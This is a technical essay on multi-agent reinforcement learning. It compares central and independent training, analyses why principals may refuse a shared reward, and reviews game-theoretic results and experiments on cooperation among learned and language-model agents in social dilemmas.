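*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) reports a very large advantage for central training, but it is poor evidence that central training is generally needed. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and each method trained for 5,000 episodes with three random seeds. The centrally trained agents, which used MAPPO, averaged a reward of 1.92, against −23.19 for agents that ran PPO independently. Yet the MAPPO agents covered only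 0.27 of the three landmarks on average, while the independent agents covered 0.96. Akella attributes the mismatch to subtle positioning by the MAPPO agents, but a simpler explanation is that neither team learned the task. The reported effect size of 2.76 is also inconsistent with the reported means and standard deviations, which imply one above 20.

A more careful experiment found that central training mostly did harm. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) had two predators chase two prey on 5×5 and 8×8 grids. Independent learners each kept a table of values for their own five actions. A central learner kept one table for its team's 25 joint actions and learned from the team's summed reward. Each method played both roles against both kinds of opponent at several speed and stamina settings, for 200,000 episodes with ten random seeds.

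The centrally trained agents did worse in both roles. The difference was statistically significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on the small grid and in all 24 on the large one. Centrally trained predators needed up to 18.2 more steps to make their two captures, and centrally trained prey survived for up to 24.4 fewer steps.

Atif and colleagues also tried to find out why. In the main comparison, each centrally trained agent chose its move by averaging over everything its partner might do. When both predators instead carried out the best joint action in the table, the time to capture faster prey on the small grid fell by 42 per cent, from 40.8 steps to 23.7. The same change made the predators 6 to 15 per cent slower on the large grid. In 80 to 94 per cent of the situations they met there, they had never tried the joint action ranked best in their table, compared with 14 to 27 per cent on the small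 grid. Even two agents can have too many joint actions to explore.

These results come from agents that used simple tables, not neural networks, in a task where one predator can catch a prey alone. They also depend on details of the code. When both teams used the same method on the large grid, changing how the independent learners chose between equally rated actions reversed which method looked better in four of six settings.

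Communication can sometimes replace a central trainer. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022) studied pairs of agents that set their own goals, some of which required both agents. When the agents chose goals independently, they rarely pursued the same one and failed to master all the goals. Nisioti and colleagues then let one agent choose a goal and send a message, which the other used to choose its own goal. The agents learned what the messages meant from their individual rewards alone, and they did as well as a pair whose goals a central trainer had aligned.

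These comparisons measure what a team gains. That is enough for a principal who owns the whole team to decide whether to train the agents on a shared reward, but when the agents have different principals, each principal will ask how a shared reward would affect their own return.

### Why a principal may refuse

In the Escape Room, training on the global reward credits both agents with the joint optimum of 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent at the lever learns to keep pulling it. But that agent's principal gets −1 instead of the 0 it would get by staying out, so it will refuse to take part unless the other principal pays it between 1 and 10.

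The principals could also draw lots for the two jobs. Each then expects (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5, which is better than 0, and neither has to pay the other. The same holds if the agents meet many times and take turns. A principal whose business always puts its agent at the lever can't expect this average and will need payment.

More agents make agreement harder. In a three-player version, the door opens only when two agents pull the lever, and the best total is 10 − 1 − 1 = 8. Since both lever-pullers are needed, each can hold out for a large share. If each demands 6, the agent at the door would have to give them 12 but receives only 10, so nobody escapes.

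In the prisoner's dilemma, training both agents on the sum of their rewards would move both principals from −2 to −1, but the decision to adopt this global reward is itself a prisoner's dilemma. An agent trained on the sum cooperates whatever the other does, and an agent trained on its own reward defects, so the principals' choice of how to train their agents has the same payoffs as the original game. Each principal would like the other to adopt the global reward, but has little reason to trust a promise to do so unless someone can check how the other agent was trained.

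### Whose rewards go into the sum

A global reward adds up numbers that different principals supply, and the size of those numbers is partly arbitrary. If B's principal multiplies all of B's rewards by 3, B's own preferences don't change: a policy that maximises its return still maximises three times that return. The sum does change:

| Outcome | Sum with the true rewards | Sum with B's rewards tripled |
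|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −2 | −4 |
| A cooperates, B defects | −3 | −3 |
| A defects, B cooperates | −3 | −9 |
| Both defect | −4 | −8 |

The trainer aims for mutual cooperation when it uses the true rewards. If B's rewards are tripled, the trainer makes A cooperate and B defect. A's principal then gets −3, worse than the −2 that A would have had without joint training. Any multiplier above 2 has this effect. A's principal can respond by multiplying A's rewards too, which gives B's principal a reason to raise its multiplier further.

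Even if B's principal is honest, a trainer who adds rewards together has to decide how much one party's loss should count against another's gain, and people disagree about this. Measuring everything in money gives a common unit, but it also gives more weight to whoever can pay more. A developer who trains a team for itself can choose the weights, but separate principals have to agree on them and then need some way to find out whether the others are reporting honestly.

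Principals may also be unwilling to share the information. Figura, Lin and colleagues (2022) consider central training generally infeasible in the real world, partly because agents may not want to reveal their local state, rewards and value estimates. For a firm, this information could include what it knows about its customers and what it would pay for a deal.

Figura and colleagues designed an algorithm that keeps these data private while all agents still maximise the team's average return. At each step, agent $i$ computes the error in its own forecast,

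$$\delta^i = r^i + \gamma V^i(s'^i) - V^i(s^i),$$

where $V^i$ is its estimate of its future return, $s^i$ is the state as it observes it, and $s'^i$ is the state it observes next. A positive error means that things went better than expected. The agents pass only these errors along a communication network. Once an agent has everyone's errors for a given step, it averages them and adjusts its own policy by the result. The algorithm tolerates delays and lost messages, and Figura and colleagues prove that the policies reach a local optimum of an approximation to the team's average return.

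Privacy is therefore more an objection to a central trainer than to a shared reward. But Figura and colleagues assume that the agents have already agreed to maximise their average reward. An agent that triples the errors it sends has the same influence as one that triples its rewards, and the exaggeration is harder to detect because the underlying data is private.

### A few laboratories, or a regulator

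A handful of companies train most of the leading models, so perhaps one of them could train all its agents for the joint welfare of their users. The company wouldn't need a rival's consent, and in many dealings it could inspect both agents. But in Project Deal, Anthropic supplied every agent in the market and still had each one bargain for its own user.

Commercial pressure points the same way. Suppose a share $q$ of all agents come from a company that trains them to cooperate unconditionally, the rest defect, and agents meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma. A user can choose between the two kinds, with expected payoffs of

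$$\text{cooperating agent: } -q - 3(1-q) = 2q - 3, \qquad \text{defecting agent: } -2(1-q) = 2q - 2.$$

A defecting agent earns its user exactly 1 more than a cooperating one, whatever the company's market share. At a 90 per cent share, the company's customers average −1.2, while a customer who switches to a selfish rival averages −0.2. Market dominance therefore doesn't protect the policy unless customers are unable to switch.

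The company could do better by training its agents to cooperate only with each other. Its customers would then average $-q - 2(1-q) = q - 2$, or −1.1 at a share of 90 per cent, while users of other agents would get −2. This gives customers a reason to stay, which grows stronger as the company's share rises. This is the best case for the few-laboratories objection, but it holds only if the agents can reliably recognise one another and business customers don't retrain or instruct their copies to defect. The company would also have to decide how to weigh its users' interests, and users would have a motive to exaggerate theirs.

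A regulator could require all developers to train their agents jointly, which would solve the problem of customers switching. It would still have to decide how much weight the shared reward gives each party, and verify what each developer had trained its agents to maximise. It also would not always want the result. If agents that set prices for competing sellers were trained on the sellers' summed profit, they would behave like a cartel at the buyers' expense. And no national regulator can bind another state's agents, so it could not impose joint training in conflicts between governments, where the stakes are highest.

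Where a regulator can observe agents' conduct, it can regulate that conduct more easily than their training. A fine of more than 1 for each defection makes cooperation the better choice for both players in the prisoner's dilemma, even if each is trained only for its own reward. In the restaurant example, the regulator could limit how many tables an assistant may hold. Neither rule requires access to anyone's training data.

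### Side payments

If a principal refuses because its agent does a job at a loss, the others can pay it. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai proposed a formula for such payments in 2013, the *coco value*, short for cooperative-competitive value. It applies to two players who can make binding agreements and transfer money. Their game is split into a part in which both receive half of the total payoff and a part in which each gains what the other loses:

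$$\text{coco}_A = \max \frac{u_A + u_B}{2} + \text{val}\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{2}\right), \qquad \text{coco}_B = \max \frac{u_A + u_B}{2} - \text{val}\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{2}\right).$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the two payoffs, the maximum is over all joint actions, and "val" is the value of the competitive part when A maximizes it and B minimizes it. The players take the joint action with the highest total payoff, then use a payment to reach these two values.

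The Escape Room gives neither player an advantage, so its competitive part is worth 0 and each player should end up with 4.5. The agent that leaves with 10 therefore pays 5.5 to the agent at the lever, which is within the range from 1 to 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents cooperate, each gets −1, and neither pays the other.

Payments also discourage exaggeration. If B's principal triples its reported payoffs, the formula lets B defect against a cooperating A but charges B 3.5. B's true result is then −3.5, worse than the −1 it would get if its principal reported honestly.

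B can now gain by understating its payoffs. If its principal reports them at 60 per cent of their true size, mutual defection seems to hurt B less than A, which strengthens B's bargaining position. The players still cooperate, but A has to transfer 0.2 to B, so B gets −0.8 and A gets −1.2. The formula determines how to divide the gains when the payoffs are known, but it doesn't make the parties reveal them. The axioms that support it for two players are also hard to extend to three or more.

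Enforceable side payments can overcome the lever-puller's refusal, but they also remove much of the need for a shared reward. Once the agent at the door is bound to pay enough, a lever-puller trained only for its own return has reason to pull the lever. Yang and colleagues set out to test whether separately trained agents can learn to offer such payments.

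## How separate training leads to bad joint outcomes

If principals refuse a shared reward, each agent learns from its own. Yang and colleagues expect this to produce bad outcomes in social dilemmas, where fear or greed leads agents to defect. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) add that decentralised training is difficult because a game may have several equilibria, some better than others, and because each agent's environment changes while its co-players learn. A game can have one of these problems without the others, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

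### Which way a learning step goes

Suppose A cooperates with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$ in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Weighting the four payoffs by their probabilities gives A's expected return:

$$V_A = -1 \cdot pq - 3p(1-q) + 0 \cdot (1-p)q - 2(1-p)(1-q) = -2 - p + 2q.$$

B's return is $V_B = -2 - q + 2p$ by symmetry, and the two add up to $-4 + p + q$. Policy-gradient training moves a policy in the direction that raises the return, so what matters is how A's own return and the sum change with $p$:

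$$\frac{\partial V_A}{\partial p} = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial (V_A + V_B)}{\partial p} = +1.$$

Neither rate depends on $q$. If A starts at $p = 0.5$ and the step size is 0.1, one step of training on A's own reward moves $p$ to 0.4, and one step on the sum moves it to 0.6. After five steps, A always defects in the first case and always cooperates in the second.

Suppose both agents train on their own rewards, and each starts with a 0.5 probability of cooperating and a return of −1.5. Each agent's first step raises its own return by 0.1 and lowers the other's by 0.2, so both returns fall to −1.6. Neither agent made a mistake, because each would have got −1.7 if it had stayed at 0.5 while the other moved. Four steps later, both always defect and receive −2.

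More data or a better optimiser would only bring the agents to mutual defection sooner. The two difficulties that Weis and colleagues name do not arise here, since a single round has only one equilibrium and defecting is A's best choice whatever B has learned. The remedy has to change the payoffs. Yang and colleagues calculate that if B gives A a reward of $\eta_C$ for cooperating and $\eta_D$ for defecting, the rate for A becomes $\eta_C - \eta_D - 1$. A therefore learns to cooperate if the reward for cooperating exceeds the reward for defecting by more than 1.

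### When the game repeats

Repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium without any payments. The simplest strategy that does this is *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Two agents that both follow it cooperate in every round and get $-1/(1-\gamma)$ each. An agent that defects gets 0 in that round and −2 in every later one, which comes to $-2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Defecting doesn't pay as long as

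$$\frac{-1}{1-\gamma} \geq \frac{-2\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \gamma \geq \frac{1}{2}.$$

Garrido-Merchán (2026) derives the threshold for other payoffs, $(T-R)/(T-P)$, in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* With the payoffs used here and $\gamma = 0.4$, cooperating is worth −1.67 and defecting −1.33, so the threat does not deter defection.

The discount factor can also stand for the probability of another round. Two agents that will probably never meet again are therefore below the threshold, however patient their principals are. A known last round also removes the threat. Neither agent has anything to lose by defecting in that round, so neither can reward cooperation in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

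Above the threshold there are many more equilibria. According to the *folk theorem*, which Fudenberg and Maskin proved in a general form in 1986, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that leaves both better off than the worst payoff the other can force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma that payoff is −2. Suppose both players cooperate in 55 per cent of rounds, and in the rest A defects while B cooperates. A averages −0.55 and B averages −1.9. B can accept this in equilibrium because refusing would mean −2 from then on. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a report of agents "reaching an equilibrium" in this game is almost no evidence of whether they cooperate.

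Which equilibrium independent learners find depends partly on whether their policies can take the previous round into account. If they can't, repeating the game only multiplies each agent's one-round return by $1/(1-\gamma)$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the pull towards defection is −100 instead of −1.

Memory makes cooperation possible, but only with a co-player that already reciprocates. Suppose B cooperates with probability $c$ after A has cooperated and with probability $d$ after A has defected. Cooperating once costs A 1 immediately. It also makes B more likely to cooperate in the next round, by $c - d$, and B's cooperation is worth 2 to A. A therefore gains from cooperating only if

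$$2\gamma(c-d) > 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad c - d > \frac{1}{2\gamma},$$

which is about 0.505 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Tit-for-tat passes easily, with $c - d = 1$. An untrained policy usually fails, because it cooperates about equally often whatever A did. The first updates therefore push A towards defection, and they push B the same way. Once both agents always defect, $c$ and $d$ are both near 0 and nothing pulls either agent back. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained only against each other ended up there.

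Independent training also gives A no reason to learn to reciprocate. If B doesn't respond to what A does, A loses 1 every time it cooperates, even if it cooperates only after B has. Reciprocating would benefit A later, once B had learned from it, but an independent learner's update doesn't account for B's learning. Other learning rules do take B's learning into account.

Even agents that start with grim trigger may not keep cooperating for long. Suppose that in one round out of 100, one of them mistakes a cooperative move for a defection. After the first mistake, both defect for good. Their expected return at $\gamma = 0.99$ falls from −100 to about −150, a drop half as large as if they had never cooperated. Learning agents also defect now and then by design, because they have to try actions to learn their effects.

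Simple learners can also end up cooperating. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) studied agents that use Q-learning. Each agent remembers one round and keeps a table of the return it expects from each action in each situation. The agents begin by always defecting, but their tables start with an overly optimistic value for cooperating after mutual defection. As they keep defecting, the estimated value of defecting falls until cooperation looks better, and they try it. At first they return to defection after each cooperative round, but they eventually settle on a policy called *Pavlov*, in which they cooperate if both players made the same move last time and defect otherwise. Bertrand and colleagues prove that this happens under suitable starting values, even if the agents occasionally choose at random.

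The proof carries over poorly to separately trained agents because both players in it share one table, so when one first tries to cooperate, the other does too. With separate tables, an agent might cooperate alone and receive −3. Pavlov also punishes a defection for only one round, so it can sustain cooperation only if $\gamma > (T-R)/(R-P)$. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, that fraction is 1 and $\gamma$ is always below 1, so the condition is never met. A defector gains 1 immediately and, after discounting, loses slightly less than 1 a round later. Bertrand and colleagues can illustrate their result with $\gamma = 0.6$ because the temptation to defect is smaller in their version of the game.

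### Two equilibria, one of them worse

Agents can also miss a good outcome that neither has any motive to spoil. In Stag Hunt, Dafoe and colleagues give each hunter 1 if both hunt the stag, −1.2 for hunting it alone and 0 for catching a hare. Joint hunting is an equilibrium, and so is catching hares separately. If B hunts with probability $q$, hunting the stag brings A

$$1 \cdot q - 1.2(1-q) = 2.2q - 1.2,$$

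which is more than 0 only if $q$ is above $1.2/2.2 \approx 0.545$.

This expression is also the rate at which A's return changes with $p$, A's own probability of hunting. If both agents start at 0.5, the rate is −0.1. With a step size of 0.1, both move to 0.49, where the rate is −0.122, so the next step is larger. As each agent hunts less, the other has less reason to hunt, and after 13 steps neither hunts the stag at all. If both start at 0.6, they both hunt with certainty after 11 steps. If each starting probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the steps are small, about 41 per cent of pairs end up hunting together.

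A shared reward makes the good outcome easier to reach but doesn't guarantee it. The sum of the two returns changes with $p$ at the rate $4.4q - 1.2$, which is positive when $q$ is above about 0.27. Two agents that train on the sum will therefore learn to hunt if $p$ and $q$ both start at 0.5, but will still learn not to hunt if both start at 0.2.

Communication is a more natural remedy. Dafoe and colleagues point out that if A announces "Stag" and B understands, B has good reason to believe it. A gains nothing by luring B into a stag hunt and then catching hares, because A's payoff from hares is 0 whatever B does. If B believes the announcement, B hunts stag, and A is then better off hunting stag too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, however, B learns nothing from A's promise to cooperate, because A would like B to cooperate whatever A intends to do.

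In some models, random exploration leads agents into the worse equilibrium instead of helping them escape it. Garrido-Merchán analyses a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4 each for a joint hunt, 3 for a hare and 1 for hunting alone. One agent at a time reconsiders its choice and usually picks the option with the higher payoff. When mistakes are common, the pair spends 26 per cent of its time hunting together and 43 per cent catching hares. When mistakes are rare, it catches hares 99.995 per cent of the time. An agent loses only 1 by mistakenly leaving a joint hunt, but 2 by mistakenly hunting alone. As mistakes become rarer, those with the larger loss nearly disappear first, so the agents can still leave the hunt but hardly ever return to it.

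A different learning rule reverses the result. In *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025), agents experiment more when their payoffs are low. They therefore leave the hare equilibrium more readily than the stag equilibrium, and the paper proves that they hunt together most of the time. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) proposes that each agent send one randomised bit of feedback per round, which is enough to steer agents towards equilibria with higher welfare. It also observes that researchers in decentralised learning have mostly studied whether agents reach an equilibrium, and much less often which one they reach.

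Both proposals require every agent to follow a particular rule. In Stag Hunt, the agents' principals have little reason to refuse, because they all prefer the joint hunt. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no rule for choosing among equilibria can help, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

### Co-players that keep changing

A standard theorem says that Q-learning finds the best policy for a single agent under three conditions. The agent must keep trying every action in every situation, its step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, and the probabilities of rewards and next states must stay fixed. An independent learner with learning co-players violates the last condition. The average reward it gets for an action $a$ at training step $k$ is

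$$\bar r_A^{(k)}(a) = \sum_b \pi_B^{(k)}(b)\, r_A(a,b),$$

where $\pi_B^{(k)}(b)$ is the probability that B chooses action $b$ at that point in its own training. The rules of the game stay the same, but $\bar r_A$ changes whenever B's policy does. This is *non-stationarity*.

In Dafoe and colleagues' Stag Hunt, for example, hunting is worth 0.78 to A while B hunts with probability 0.9. If B's probability drops to 0.4, hunting is worth −0.32 to A. Suppose A keeps 100 rounds of experience from each period and learns from all of them equally. A then estimates the value of hunting at the average, 0.23, and goes on hunting at a loss. Many algorithms reuse old experience in this way because it reduces the amount of new data they need, and this is safe when the environment is fixed.

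A centralised critic avoids this particular error, but Garrido-Merchán notes that the policies themselves still keep moving, so learning need not settle down.

Matching pennies shows how learning can fail to settle even if neither agent makes any errors of estimation. A wins if two coins show the same side, and B wins if they differ. Let $x$ and $y$ measure how far A and B lean towards heads, with 0 meaning an even mix. A's expected winnings are then proportional to $xy$ and B's to $-xy$. If both follow their own gradients with step size $\eta$, they move to

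$$x' = x + \eta y, \qquad y' = y - \eta x, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

The only equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$, and every step takes the agents further from it. With $\eta = 0.1$, their distance from the equilibrium grows 2.7-fold in 200 steps. A smaller step size slows this growth but can't stop it.

A better algorithm, the *extragradient* method, can bring the agents to equilibrium in this game. Each agent takes a trial step, computes its gradient there, and applies that gradient from its original position. The distance from equilibrium then shrinks by about 0.5 per cent per step. The method would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because A's gradient is −1 at every position.

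According to Garrido-Merchán, Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that a broad class of learning rules cannot always reach a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. These rules are smooth, have no memory, and let each agent use its own payoffs but not those of the others. Agents from rival firms would normally not know each other's payoffs either. However, Hart and Mas-Colell later found rules that do reach equilibrium in repeated play by using randomness and a memory of two rounds.

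*No-regret* algorithms guarantee that, even if the co-player changes, their average payoff over time is at least as high as the best single action would have earned against the moves the co-player actually made. In the prisoner's dilemma, this guarantee is harmful. Always defecting would have earned exactly 1 more in every round in which the agent cooperated, so a no-regret agent has to stop cooperating in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Against tit-for-tat, it ends up with about −2 per round, although it could have earned −1 by cooperating. The guarantee treats the co-player's moves as fixed, but tit-for-tat would have moved differently if the agent had.

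### Games that independent learners handle well

Separate learning can work well in two-player games of pure conflict, where there is no joint gain to miss. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that two separately trained agents can approach an equilibrium in these games using only their own data, provided that one learns faster than the other and they agree beforehand which one will.

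The other well-understood class consists of *potential games*. In these, whenever one agent changes its policy alone, its return changes by exactly as much as a single function $\Phi$ that is the same for all agents. An agent that raises its own return this way therefore also raises $\Phi$, even if the agents' rewards differ. The agents can reach an equilibrium by taking turns switching to a better policy. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) points out that someone has to schedule these turns, and develops a method in which all agents update at once. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves convergence for games with changing states, though it assumes that each learner receives exact values rather than estimates.

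In a two-agent game, an agent may not know in advance whether the two have the same reward or opposed rewards. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) presents a single algorithm that converges in both cases. The number of training steps it may need grows with the inverse sixth power of the permitted error, so halving that error can multiply the training time by 64.

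These theorems are about reaching an equilibrium, which may still be a poor one. The prisoner's dilemma is itself a potential game. Each switch to defection earns the agent that makes it exactly 1, so $\Phi$ can simply be the number of defectors. Stag Hunt is one too:

| Agents that cooperate or hunt the stag | Prisoner's dilemma: $\Phi$ | Prisoner's dilemma: sum of returns | Stag Hunt: $\Phi$ | Stag Hunt: sum of returns |
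|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| One | 1 | −3 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Neither | 2 | −4 | 1.2 | 0 |

When agents train separately, each changes its behavior to raise its own return. In the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt, every such change also raises a single function of the agents' joint behavior, called the game's potential. In the prisoner's dilemma, the potential is highest at the outcome with the lowest joint return, so the agents end up there. In Stag Hunt, the potential has two peaks, and the higher one is the worse outcome for the hunters.

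Independent learning works best when the peaks of $\Phi$ are also good joint outcomes. If all agents receive the same reward, $\Phi$ can be that reward, although the agents may still stop at a lower peak. It also helps if the better equilibrium is the safer one. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents get 3 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. The first option is better when the other agent picks it with a probability above 1/4, so learners that start by picking it about half the time find the better equilibrium without help.

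Traffic falls between these cases. Suppose two routes cross a city, each with a wide road that takes an hour and a narrow road whose travel time in hours equals the share of all drivers using it. Drivers split evenly between the routes and need 1.5 hours each. The city then opens a short link that lets drivers take both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. A narrow road never takes longer than an hour, so no driver loses by using the link, and the only stable outcome is for everyone to use it. Each trip then takes 2 hours, half an hour longer than before the link opened. Choosing a route is a potential game, so independent learners can be expected to settle on this outcome.

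## What experiments with separately trained agents have found

Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is a single move, but agents in richer environments have to learn how to cooperate while they learn whether cooperating increases their reward. Experiments in which each agent learns from its own reward mostly support the third premise, although researchers usually picked games that they expected to be social dilemmas. With language models, only experiments that train the model on its own reward test the premise directly. Experiments that only prompt a finished model show how cooperative it is before any such training.

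### Gathering and Wolfpack

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners in two games on a grid. Each agent had its own small neural network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and saw only the part of the grid around it.

In *Gathering*, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, which grow back after a fixed delay. The agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no reward, but removing it lets the other agent collect all the apples until it returns. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often if apples were scarce or if removal lasted long, and less often if apples were plentiful. When apples grew back faster than an agent could pick them, even the most patient agents didn't learn to attack.

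Leibo and colleagues then played policies trained in the peaceful settings against policies trained in the aggressive ones. Most of the resulting social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

In the game *Wolfpack*, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The agents hunted together more often when this distance or the extra reward for being there together was increased. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Separately trained agents can therefore learn to cooperate without help if the game rewards cooperation directly enough.

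It is hard to predict from these games what better learners would do. In both of them, agents with a higher discount factor defected more. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation depends on agents caring about the future, but attacking a rival in Gathering takes effort now and yields apples later, so patient agents have more reason to do it. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that larger networks made the harder behaviour in each game easier to learn, whether or not it was cooperative. Aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

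### Cleanup

With more than two players, an agent can leave the work to others. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, studied this in *Cleanup*, a five-player game. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect from a field, which is watered by a separate river. At each step, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40 per cent of the river. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and at that point no apples grow. Every episode starts in that state, so nobody gets an apple until someone cleans. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the field. Agents can also fine each other, in which case the agent imposing the fine loses 1 and the agent receiving it loses 50. Researchers still use the game, including in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced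 Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which runs it on a grid of 20 by 25 squares with episodes of 1,000 steps.

To check that Cleanup is a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues trained some agents that could not clean and gave the others a small group reward so that they would clean. Agents did better if all cooperated than if all defected, but an agent did better still by staying in the field while the others cleaned. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports the same pattern among people who played the game.

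Ordinary independent learners failed to find good joint outcomes in Cleanup. They also failed in *Harvest*, where apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. An apple regrows in an empty spot with probability 0.05 per step if at least three apples surround it. With one apple nearby the probability is 0.005, and with none it is zero, so agents that pick everything permanently destroy the patch.

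Agents may also neglect the river because they have trouble learning that cleaning it leads to apples, which they get later and in another place. Hughes and colleagues gave the same learners a penalty for earning more than the others, as a rough model of guilt. In groups of five such agents, two cleaned steadily and the group did well. The benefit disappeared when the penalty came late, which suggests that the agents needed an immediate signal that free-riding was bad. A better learning algorithm might therefore prevent part of the failure without the penalty, but an agent that understood perfectly how cleaning leads to apples would still prefer others to do it.

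In the Escape Room, Yang and colleagues found that no agent trained by standard methods for its own reward ended up with a positive reward. The game is small enough that delayed effects are a less likely explanation for this result.

In later experiments, the agents are often less separate than the research agenda assumes. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains independent learners in nine social-dilemma environments, including Cleanup, but its main training curves for these learners come from agents that share one network. Sharing a network speeds up training but makes it harder for agents to develop different policies. A good outcome in Cleanup requires some agents to clean while others harvest, so sharing a network could itself cause some of the failure to cooperate. Faster training matters in practice because training in Melting Pot, an earlier suite of such games, could take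 more than 1,000 processors.

### Language models trained on their own reward

The agents in these games started with no knowledge. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that had already learned from human text would end up the same way. They trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three two-player games of ten rounds each.

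The training method was a multi-agent version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model plays a game several times with the same random events. A player's actions in one run become more likely if they led to a higher return than that player got in the other runs. Each player learns only from its own reward.

- In the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. The prompt calls the moves A and B so that models don't simply recognise the game.
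- In *Split No-Comm*, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know all the values. Each states how many items it wants, and if they ask for more than there are, each gets a share in proportion to its demand.
- In *Trust-and-Split*, the players divide ten coins. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message before they state their demands, and both then see the hands and proposals.

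In the two splitting games, the players do best jointly by giving each item to whoever values it more and sharing items of equal value. Greedy play means demanding everything. The table gives the average reward per player and round:

| Game | Both cooperate | Both play greedily | After training on own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 83.5 |
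| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 29.0 |

The last column averages three runs per game, in which the model sometimes played against its own earlier versions. Without those earlier versions as opponents, Piche and colleagues saw every model family converge to greedy play in all three games. This is unsurprising given the payoffs. In Split No-Comm, demanding everything raises a player's payoff by about 14 per round whatever the other does, and lowers the other's by about 59. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which defection harms the other player even more, relative to what the defector gains, than in the version with payoffs from −3 to 0.

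The models all learned to play greedily, but their payoffs changed in different ways during training. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above the greedy payoff and fell to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models rose above the greedy payoff for a while before collapsing, whereas Llama and Gemma started with low payoffs and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other the truth about their hands but still demanded all the coins.

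A small model could learn the cooperative policy. When Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the sum of both players' rewards, it earned 49.9 per round in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum, compared with 27.5 when it was trained on its own reward. They found no difference when they made the number of rounds random instead of fixing it at ten, which suggests that the lower earnings weren't due to a known last round removing the threat of retaliation.

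Both players ran on the same weights, so they were not separately trained in the strict sense, even though each had its own reward. The experiments also cover only small models and pairs of players. The result depends on how the agents learn. Piche and colleagues' own remedy, a training rule that takes the co-player's gains into account, produced cooperation in most runs, and Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation by training agents against varied co-players.

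### Language models that only follow a prompt

In studies of prompted models, the model reads the rules of a game and plays with fixed weights, so the studies can't show how training it for its own reward would change it. An early example is GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of language-model agents share a resource. According to *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the agents often used the resource up.

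Guo and colleagues tested eight newer models in harder versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Teams of five copies of the same model had to work out hidden rules, such as which pair of tools clears which kind of waste, over five trials of up to 400 steps. The agents couldn't communicate, but each kept notes from one trial to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games. Learning the rules often raised returns, but in the Cleanup version fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. In the Harvest version, every team eventually used up the apples, even though the strongest model had discussed the dilemma in its notes. When five different models played together, a single cooperative agent could keep the river usable by accepting a lower return, but it couldn't save the apples. Each model played only three configurations of each game, and the hidden rules make it hard to tell whether agents were unwilling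 to cooperate or didn't understand the environment.

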